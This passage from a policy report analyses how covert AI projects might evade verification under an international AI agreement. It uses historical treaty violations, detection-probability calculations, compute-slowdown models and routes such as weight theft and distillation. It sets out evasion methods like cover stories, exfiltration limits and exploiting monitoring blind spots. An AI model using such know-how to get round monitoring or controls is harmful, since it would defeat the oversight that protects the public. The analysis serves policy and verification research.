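| 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% | 1.4 years |

A search with a 20 percent chance of finding a covert project each year would find it within ten years in nearly 90 percent of cases. But if the project could become dangerous within two years, it would still be hidden at that point in nearly two-thirds of cases. The median times also understate how long detection takes, because a first tip may be too ambiguous to act on.

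Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong together. Suppose that in any year informants and foreign intelligence each have an 8 percent chance of exposing a hidden project, and chip accounting has a 6 percent chance. If the methods fail independently, the probability that all three miss the project is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.94, or about 0.80, so the yearly chance of discovery is about 20 percent.

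In practice, the layers of detection will often fail together. A small, loyal team gives verifiers few potential whistleblowers and foreign agencies few people to recruit. A government that bought chips before any register existed evades chip accounting and can divide the chips among sites too small for satellite analysts to notice. Baker and colleagues point out that layers can also reinforce one another, since a government needs people to tamper with chips or monitoring devices, and those people may talk. This helps most at declared sites, where there is monitoring equipment to tamper with.

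To see how much shared blind spots matter, suppose half of all covert projects are careless, with a 35 percent chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 5 percent chance. The average in the first year is still 20 percent. But the other parties would have found only 56 percent of the projects after five years, compared with 67 percent in the table, and 69 percent after ten years, compared with 89 percent. Nearly all the projects still hidden would be careful ones, and the average chance of discovering each one in the eleventh year would be less than 6 percent. Ten years without a discovery would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance than the simple formula implies.

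The yearly chance of discovery also changes over a project's life. It is probably highest while builders are working and equipment is arriving, and lower once a small staff is running the site. It could rise again if the project expands or tries to replace broken chips.

### How confident anyone should be

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the optimistic estimates are judgements. One commenter in an online discussion of Plan A put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent. He was imagining a world that had already dismantled its advanced chip industry, where governments would be unusually determined to look. He didn't give a period, and the yearly chance would be about 11 percent if he meant ten years or 45 percent if he meant two. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that its combination of methods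 makes it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep a distributed training operation secret, though MIRI advocates the agreement that those methods would protect.

Much of the more cautious literature is hopeful about future verification. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are verifiable, but say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments succeed at chip tracking and monitoring, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their breaking point could therefore be too optimistic for an agreement between rivals, even if intelligence agencies can find smaller sites than open-source analysts can.

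The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* suggests further work on better tools, including privacy-preserving AI audits and lie detectors, which the project calls "AI Silver Bullet" technologies. In a privacy-preserving audit, an automated system would examine secret material and release only a short answer, such as whether it had found a violation. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a limited version, using secure hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

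An AI auditor might search for hidden projects in government records that no foreign inspector could see. Baker and colleagues note that operators could wipe the AI's memory afterwards, unlike a human's, but say it is unclear when AI will be reliable enough. The auditor would also see only the records it was given, and a government could leave its covert project out of them.

A reliable lie detector would be more powerful, because even a tiny project needs someone to authorise it. Verifiers could ask senior officials whether they knew of any undeclared AI development. No such device exists, and older research is not encouraging. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) described a report, at least a decade old, by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON found no compelling evidence for using remote monitoring of physiological signals in operations, and no scientific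 evidence that anyone could detect intent. These findings are only partly relevant, because verifiers would question people in person about things they had already done.

Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. The AI Futures Project recognises this danger but would speed up the work if researchers did it openly, so that no single government or company could control the result. Openly developed detectors would still need to be very accurate. One that wrongly flagged 1% of honest people would give verifiers about 100 false alarms to investigate each time they tested 10,000 honest officials.

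## How earlier treaty violations were hidden and found

The best evidence on how covert AI projects might be detected comes from other fields, because nobody has yet had to search for one under a treaty. In four well-documented cases, governments or companies secretly broke agreements on biological weapons, nuclear material or ozone-depleting gases, and outsiders eventually found out.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

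The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to the University of Maryland's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In late 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

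Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked under civilian cover, many of them in a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*).

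A University of Maryland presentation (2013) describes how officials kept this large workforce quiet by giving people different cover stories. They told local residents that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian. They told people with more access that the institute was developing defences against biological attack, which the convention allows. The Soviet Union did have a secret defensive programme, and *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) reports that it served as cover for the offensive one. Only people with a special clearance officially knew about the weapons. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, 30 people had that clearance.

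This makes a large staff less of a safeguard than it seems. At the reporting rate assumed earlier, 0.1 percent per person a year, the yearly chance of at least one report would be over 98 percent if all 4,200 employees knew, but only 3 percent if 30 did. The number who knew was probably in between, because employees could guess. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, thought only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

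The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military installation in Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany published a rumour about it that October. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

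Experts argued about this evidence for more than a decade. An American assessment from around March 1980, published in the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented, saying the evidence did not show current production. The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who doubted the American explanation and told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet one. He changed his mind after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, when autopsy slides and wind records pointed to the installation. He still estimated that a gram of spores or less had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American analysts thought it must have been pounds.

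Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, provided much better evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The two governments confronted Moscow privately in May 1990, 15 years after the convention took effect, but Soviet leaders denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme closed, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the military's own institutes remain secret and that Russia reversed the admission after Vladimir Putin came to power.

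The national leaders did not fully control the programme. According to the University of Maryland's presentation, the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying the stockpiles by November 1986, but the military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions and continued advanced research. Yeltsin later complained that his own experts had tried to hide the truth from him. A government could therefore sign an AI agreement in good faith while some of its officials protected a covert project.

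The Soviet Union gained little from its biological weapons program. It stockpiled only older, unmodified strains, and its genetically engineered ones were not ready until about 1990, when the country was close to collapse. Its means of delivery were weak, and the weapons could not deter anyone because it could not admit to having them. Leading Soviet biologists gained more from the program. Zilinskas argues that they had little interest in weapons but used the military argument to get money for genetic engineering.

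Soviet officials also told weapons scientists that the United States was still cheating. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says that an American deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied a secret US programme, may have reinforced that belief. The evidence is thin, since the available Politburo documents do not mention the campaign. Still, under an AI agreement, a false rumour about a rival's covert project could plausibly help officials justify a real one of their own.

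### Iraq's secret enrichment programme

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. But from the early 1980s, Iraq secretly developed ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, including large electromagnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors checked the declared fuel.

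Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the nuclear inspections of the time were meant to account for material at known sites. Inspectors missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, but no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site covered by these inspections. This fits the expectation that a violator will choose the route with the weakest checks.

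The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, after which the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. Iraq's first declaration, that April, covered only material it had already reported. According to FAS, Iraqis had buried most of the electromagnetic equipment, then dug it up and driven it between sites. The second inspection team found it at military camps. While guards kept inspectors out at the front of one camp, a convoy left by the back, and inspectors photographed it as Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

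Iraq had also planned to exploit the inspection schedule. Its officials later admitted that they had intended to divert all their highly enriched uranium, which was under safeguards, just after a routine inspection in November 1990. They expected to have it ready for a weapon by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The IAEA concluded that wartime damage had stopped the plan before any fuel was diverted, and that the violation would have been "readily detectable". But to detect it in time, inspectors would have had to return before the Iraqis finished. For this reason, the IAEA schedules inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, though Baker notes criticism that modern enrichment is too fast for these intervals.

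Iraq never got a bomb, and the IAEA had dismantled its nuclear programme by the time inspectors left in December 1998. The discovery of the programme also led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors investigate suspected secret sites. But Iraq's history of concealment made its later denials hard to believe. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq had illegal weapons programmes, but found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme.

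### Iran's sites at Natanz and Fordow

Iran belonged to the same treaty and was under the same kind of safeguards. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. It is unclear whether the group learned this on its own or with help from a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors visited in early 2003 and established that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it and had tested centrifuges with undeclared material. It was less clear that the unfinished plant was a violation, because Iran's agreement at the time required it to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

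Fordow was much smaller, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges in tunnels under a mountain. Construction was under way by about 2006. Iran told the IAEA about the site in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly. American officials said at the time that their agencies had been watching it for years. If so, part of the delay in exposing the site occurred because governments that suspected a violation wanted stronger evidence before they accused anyone.

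Both cases support Baker's view that inspectors depend on outside tips to find undeclared sites. With a tip and legal access, inspectors can learn a lot. After Iran began applying the Additional Protocol, they sampled three suspected sites and found processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Even so, Baker reports that for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the stronger safeguards had undeclared activity.

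Exposure led to years of UN sanctions and eventually to the 2015 deal, which limited enrichment. But Iran kept its plants at Natanz and Fordow and later enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade. Of the three governments, it gained the most from what it had hidden, although it had not built a weapon by June 2025, when American aircraft bombed both plants.

### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would continue to leak it, but emissions should have declined. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012.

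The scientists could detect the increase without access to any factory, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, but finding the source was harder. In 2019, researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas, mainly because it was cheap.

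The Chinese government tightened inspections and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their earlier level. The companies had saved money for several years. Enforcement probably worked quickly because the state had little reason to protect the companies, whereas the Soviet and Iraqi governments ran their programmes themselves.

### Detection lags and the violations nobody found

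In the table, detection lag is the time from the first clear violation (for Fordow, the start of construction) to the evidence that led other parties to act. Several starting dates are approximate.

| Case | Start | Evidence acted on | Lag | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1990 | 15 years | Defector, after an accident raised suspicion |
| Iraqi enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | About 9 years | Inspectors with wider access after a war |
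| Iranian work leading to Natanz | 1991 | 2002 | About 11 years | Opposition group, then inspectors |
| Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | About 3 years | Foreign intelligence |
| CFC-11 | About 2012 | 2018 | About 6 years | Atmospheric measurements |

The length of these lags depends on how much evidence is required. The Soviet lag would be four or five years if measured to the reports from Sverdlovsk, which prompted American protests but did not stop the programme.

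The table also leaves out undiscovered violations. Suppose each violator has a 5 percent chance of being discovered every year, and historians look back 20 years after the violations began. They would know of about 64 percent of the cases, which would have taken an average of about nine years to discover. The true average, including cases still to be discovered, would be 20 years.

Baker acknowledges this problem but gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed secret. States with nuclear weapons usually want others to know, since the weapons bring deterrence and prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government could use a secret model for hacking or research without announcing it. Disclosures by new leaders are of little use to an agreement that needs to catch violations quickly.

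Baker also finds that the strongest verification system for each of the three types of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, though he says the Additional Protocol is nearly untested against secret nuclear facilities. There have also been false alarms, including the claims about Iraq in 2003. Another came in the 1980s, when the United States accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain". Investigators eventually found the accusation unsubstantiated.

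### Banning only what can be checked

Negotiators can also avoid a verification problem by excluding the activity that is hardest to verify. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They needed inspections because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a tester could muffle the signal by setting off a bomb in a large cavity. Supporters and opponents of a complete ban disagreed about how practical this muffling was.

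The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the superpowers kept developing weapons for decades through underground tests, which it allowed. Baker finds no clear violation of the treaty, though there is mixed evidence that the 1979 Vela incident was a secret test. A later American-Soviet treaty banned underground explosions above a set size. A worldwide network of about 300 sensors, built to monitor a complete test ban that is still not in force, has since detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

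An AI agreement that restricts only large training runs makes the same kind of compromise, but algorithmic progress would make its limit less stable. Daley also points out that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computation when they answer questions. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify the complete test ban, and he thinks AI verification will have to develop much faster.

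### What carries over to AI chips

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI are most alike in their supply chains. Obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment used to produce them. Suppliers can also help investigators after a violation. In November 1991, inspectors in Iraq identified the manufacturers of several pieces of nuclear equipment despite what the IAEA (1991) called "persistent efforts" to conceal the purchases.

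Large sites and big teams are less useful clues to a secret AI project. American intelligence suspected the Sverdlovsk installation before the anthrax escaped, but knowing where a building is does not show what people do inside it. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI data centres in between. They are large and visible, but their chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. An operator could also copy the Soviet cover stories by telling most engineers they were working on an ordinary commercial model.

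Hidden chips are more ambiguous evidence of a violation than hidden centrifuges because the chips may have a lawful use. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility secret, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. Undeclared chips, however, might belong to a university or a company that neglected its paperwork. Uranium also gives off radiation and CFC-11 leaves a distinctive trace in the air, but AI training releases mainly heat, which is the same whatever the chips are computing.

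The greatest difference is that people can copy software. Inspectors in Iraq could destroy the enrichment machines, and the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* shows them supervising the demolition of a weapons building. Seizing the chips that trained a model would not remove copies of the model stored elsewhere. Inspectors who arrived years late could still stop Iraq from getting a bomb, because it had not finished making one. A covert AI project might finish before the other parties had enough evidence to act, even if that took only three years, as it did at Fordow.

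## How fast a project with few chips can advance

Whether a covert AI project could finish within three years depends largely on how much a shortage of chips would slow it. Developers use chips to train models, to test new ideas in experiments, and to run finished models (inference). Inference becomes part of research once AI systems can write code and plan experiments themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for training, experiments and inference as three separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and good data.

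### Large experiments suffer most

The 500,000 H100e hidden in the Plan A scenario would be a tiny share of the world's chips, but they could still train a very large model. If each chip again sustains 40 percent of its peak rate, they would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in under an hour and a half. A run a thousand times larger would occupy all of them for 58 days.

Inference would probably be a looser constraint. If one AI researcher needs one H100e to run, and the project devotes a third of its chips to this, it could run about 167,000 AI researchers. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 people. The one-chip figure is an assumption, and the comparison applies only once AI can do those people's jobs.

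Experiments are harder to fit in, because research needs many of them. Testing a new method at a tenth of the size of the project's 58-day run would use all its chips for nearly six days, so it could run about 60 such tests a year. Transparent projects with 100 million H100e could run more than 12,000. A small stock of chips limits large experiments most, so the value of chip limits depends on how much AI research needs large ones.

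### A sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI, would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power for research and development. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times slower. The project says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The post with this estimate does not show the calculation, which presumably comes from the project's model of AI progress. An earlier version of that model appeared as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

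A tenfold cut in chips would cause less than a tenfold slowdown if research has diminishing returns. One cause of diminishing returns, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping-on-toes", is that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A project with fewer chips could also drop its least promising experiments first.

The Plan A scenario has about 100 million H100e in AI research and development, half of the world's stock. A covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as many. If every tenfold cut in compute slowed progress sixfold, at any scale, the project would advance about 60 times more slowly (6 raised to the power log₁₀(200)). Using the ends of the interval for the sixfold ratio gives slowdowns of 18 and 120 times. This extrapolation is this report's illustration, not an estimate by the AI Futures Project.

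Estimates of how fast a covert project can advance depend a good deal on how many chips it has hidden and what it is compared with. In *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team says a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. The table applies the same formula to that ratio and to larger hidden stocks of chips.

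| Covert project | Compared with | Times less computing power | Times slower (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 100 million H100e | 200 | 60 (18 to 120) |
| 1.5 million H100e | 100 million H100e | 67 | 26 (10 to 44) |
| 2.8 million H100e | 100 million H100e | 36 | 16 (7 to 25) |
| Team member's comparison | Leading companies before the deal | 30 | 14 (6 to 22) |

The last row may be the fairest comparison, because several competing companies would share the 100 million chips and repeat some of each other's work. The delay also depends on how long an intelligence explosion would take at full speed, which nobody knows. A project 60 times slower would need 60 years if the full-speed version took a year, or five years if it took a month.

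The ratio may not hold over such a wide range. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a team member imagined a covert project with 100,000 GPUs in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. By 2040 the project had made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and was a few years from fully automating AI research, after which it would probably reach superintelligence within a few more years. The formula implies that a project with 100,000 chips advances about 216 times slower than one with 100 million. If "a few years" means three, going from full automation to superintelligence would take about five days with 100 million chips, which seems far too fast. The team member was unsure of the story, so it may be a loose guess. If it is roughly right, the formula exaggerates how much a very small stock of chips slows a project down.

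A new kind of algorithm could also make the calculation irrelevant. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that, if a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a covert project with 1.5 million H100e would already have the raw computing power of more than a million brains and would lack only the right software. *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* includes a reply to a similar worry, which is that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier seem rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

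### Most recent ideas were cheap to test

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, the paper estimates how many operations the original experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was.

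MIRI interprets the results as showing that about two-thirds of the innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and that about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's limits on unmonitored chips would therefore have blocked only about a third of the innovations. Even a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half.

The transformer is the most striking case. Its inventors tested it on one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. All the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 28 hours. Testing other ideas took almost no computation but needed more hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

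These figures leave out much of the computing used in research. Barnett counted the experiments that researchers published, so the total excludes failed ideas, most later tests on larger models, and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the researchers had little reason to save computing power, and people with fewer chips might have run smaller experiments or stopped bad ones sooner.

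New ideas are also taking more computation to develop. Among innovations that required significant computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. An evader with 16 H100s could not keep up. A government with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could run 500 such sets of experiments at once and finish them in about a month.

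### Ideas that work only at scale

The usual reply is that a small test does not prove an idea will work in a large model. MIRI agrees and would use this for verification, by having inspectors check the code of medium-sized runs against a list of approved techniques to find unfamiliar methods. A covert project could then not test a new method at scale on monitored chips without risking discovery, but it could still test it on hidden chips.

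*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how much scale matters. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested, combined with published estimates for those they could not test, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

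They then compared transformers of increasing size with LSTMs, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. When they extended these trends to the scale of 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they found a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

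Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers would get less benefit from new methods, and they might never notice some of the best ones because they look unimpressive in small tests. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly argued that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small lab is unlikely to find a way to build superintelligence with little computing power.

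The study's figure for 2023 is uncertain. It is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured trend would change it considerably. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have since become important.

The transformer is also a difficult case for chip limits. Its inventors needed very little hardware to find it, yet it produced the largest scale-dependent gain in the study.

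"Large scale" also means something different for a government than for a small evader. Sixteen H100s would need more than three weeks to perform 1.3 × 10^22 operations, but 500,000 would need about a minute. Scale would hold back a covert project that large only if testing the next important ideas required experiments far larger than a typical 2023 training run. That is possible, but the AI Futures Project still lists the effect of limiting large experiments as an open research question.

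### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls limited computing power one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. The objection is that AI might supply a vast number of researchers, but they would all be waiting for experiments to finish.

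Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this into a question about one number. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, both human and AI. F combines them into total research effort. The exponent φ captures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ captures the loss from working in parallel, and θ is a constant.

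The disputed number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments within F. If σ is above 1, many good researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for example by choosing better experiments. An explosion then requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, experiments cap research effort, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. If φ did exceed 1, even a fixed team of humans would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

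To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought many more chips per employee, and this pattern gave an estimate of 2.58. But models were also growing, and experiments near the frontier were becoming more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for that, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can hardly replace experiments.

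The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the paper assumes, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. It warns that this assumption could badly distort the lower estimate.

A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a LessWrong post with the same title as Forethought's note, doubted that unlimited research labour would speed up progress by only about tenfold. Such a low ceiling would suggest either that today's researchers happen to be at a special level, or that replacing them with fewer, weaker and slower people would make little difference. The dispute is still open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, acknowledges that experiments could be a bottleneck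 but leaves them out of its model.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether an intelligence explosion is possible does not depend on the number of chips. If one is possible, a covert project's small stock of chips delays it but does not prevent it.

The model also implies that even clever AI researchers would not make up for a covert project's shortage of chips, since they need chips to run. Once AI does nearly all the research, a project with 200 times fewer chips has 200 times fewer AI researchers and 200 times less computing power for experiments. Its research effort is then 200 times smaller whatever σ is, and its progress is slower by a factor of 200^λ, or about 60 when λ is 0.78. The same λ turns a tenfold cut into a sixfold slowdown, so the AI Futures Project's ratio is at least consistent with a moderate loss from parallel work.

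Before that point, σ matters more. A government could assign thousands of human researchers to a project with few chips. If good researchers can make up for missing experiments, the project would be much less than 60 times slower.

### Why the starting date matters

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research as a large set of tasks that depend on one another. At first, only humans can do some of these tasks, and those tasks slow down the rest. In a simple case where AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster. If AI did 99 percent, it would go a hundred times faster. Starting with a slightly more capable model could therefore make a covert project's research much faster.

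A project that begins before AI can do the work of top researchers has to rely on scarce human experts. A researcher at MIRI guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them. Tracking those 500 people would achieve little once a covert project could run copies of a model that does their work. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon, and says nobody knows when AI will be capable enough to make verification much harder.

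In the Plan A scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. A covert project would still have to develop an AI that could take over research, using only a small fraction of the world's chips. If the deal came a few years later, the project could start with a copy of such an AI.

The imaginary project with 100,000 GPUs would be much more likely to finish undiscovered if it started with an AI that could already do AI research. Without one, if it started in 2030 and "a few years" again means three, it would need about 13 years to automate AI research and another three to reach superintelligence. If the other parties had a 20 percent chance of finding it each year, they would do so before it finished in about 97 percent of cases. With such an AI, it would need only the last three years, and they would find it in time in about half of cases.

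## What a covert project can take from others

An AI that could already do AI research would save a covert project years of work, and the project would not have to build that AI itself. It could download a model, steal a better one, train on the answers of models it can't steal, and learn from other people's research or hire the researchers. A shortage of chips slows only the work that the project has to do itself.

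### The model anyone can download

Some companies publish the weights, or trained parameters, of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify these open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months. Both figures come from an index that combines many tests. On that index, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

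The lag may be longer than four months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers of open models may be training on the public questions, deliberately or not. Some of the longer lag on private questions could also be an error, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may not run them properly. An October 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

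Governments could not recall models that people had already downloaded, but they could mostly prevent better ones from becoming available. MIRI's draft would prohibit large new training runs, and Plan A would keep the weights of frontier models inside guarded data centres. The best model that a covert project could freely download would then stay roughly as capable as it was when the agreement began.

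### Stolen weights

A covert project that stole the best closed model instead of downloading the best open one would gain between four and ten months of progress at the 2026 pace. Under one estimate in the previous section, the project would advance 14 times more slowly than the leading companies did before the deal. At that rate, it would need about 5 to 12 years to make the same progress alone.

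In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission that China's reasons for stealing AI were becoming stronger. Anthropic had not released Mythos, a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, so the Chinese government would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn also noted that many AI companies are young and inexperienced with sophisticated espionage. But he cited no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say how much a covert project could get through theft.

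Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are large files in known places. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, would limit the data leaving research data centres to about one megabyte a second. Sending out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up the whole allowance for 23 days. A thief who could use only 1 percent of it without being noticed would need more than six years. The limit would not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. The data centres that serve customers would also need strong protection, because companies would still have to send the weights there.

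### Answers from stronger models

Developers can distill a stronger model by training their own on its answers, without a break-in. Lohn reports that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. The three companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Lohn does not estimate how much those developers gained.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are the usual example of how much work a developer can save. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that these models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computation. It credits this partly to better algorithms, including distillation, but does not separate distillation's contribution from the rest. The often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million overstates the savings because it excludes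 earlier research and experiments. Analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Limits on outgoing data would do little to prevent distillation, because AI companies already sell the answers that copies are trained on. A million answers of 3,000 words each would come to about 18 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the trillion-parameter model's size. Companies can look for suspicious customers or try to spoil the copies. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in March 2026 included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product. He says it is unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. Senators introduced a bill in April 2026 that might make it explicitly illegal.

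Under a halt, a covert project could learn only from models that already exist, whereas under paced scaling the models available to it would keep improving. Plan A calls for continued public access to these models. It would require companies to log high-risk uses and would allow complete privacy only for models behind the frontier, so investigators might be able to trace large-scale collection of answers. The covert project would also need its own chips to train on the answers, and these would not show it how the stronger model was made.

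### Methods and the people who know them

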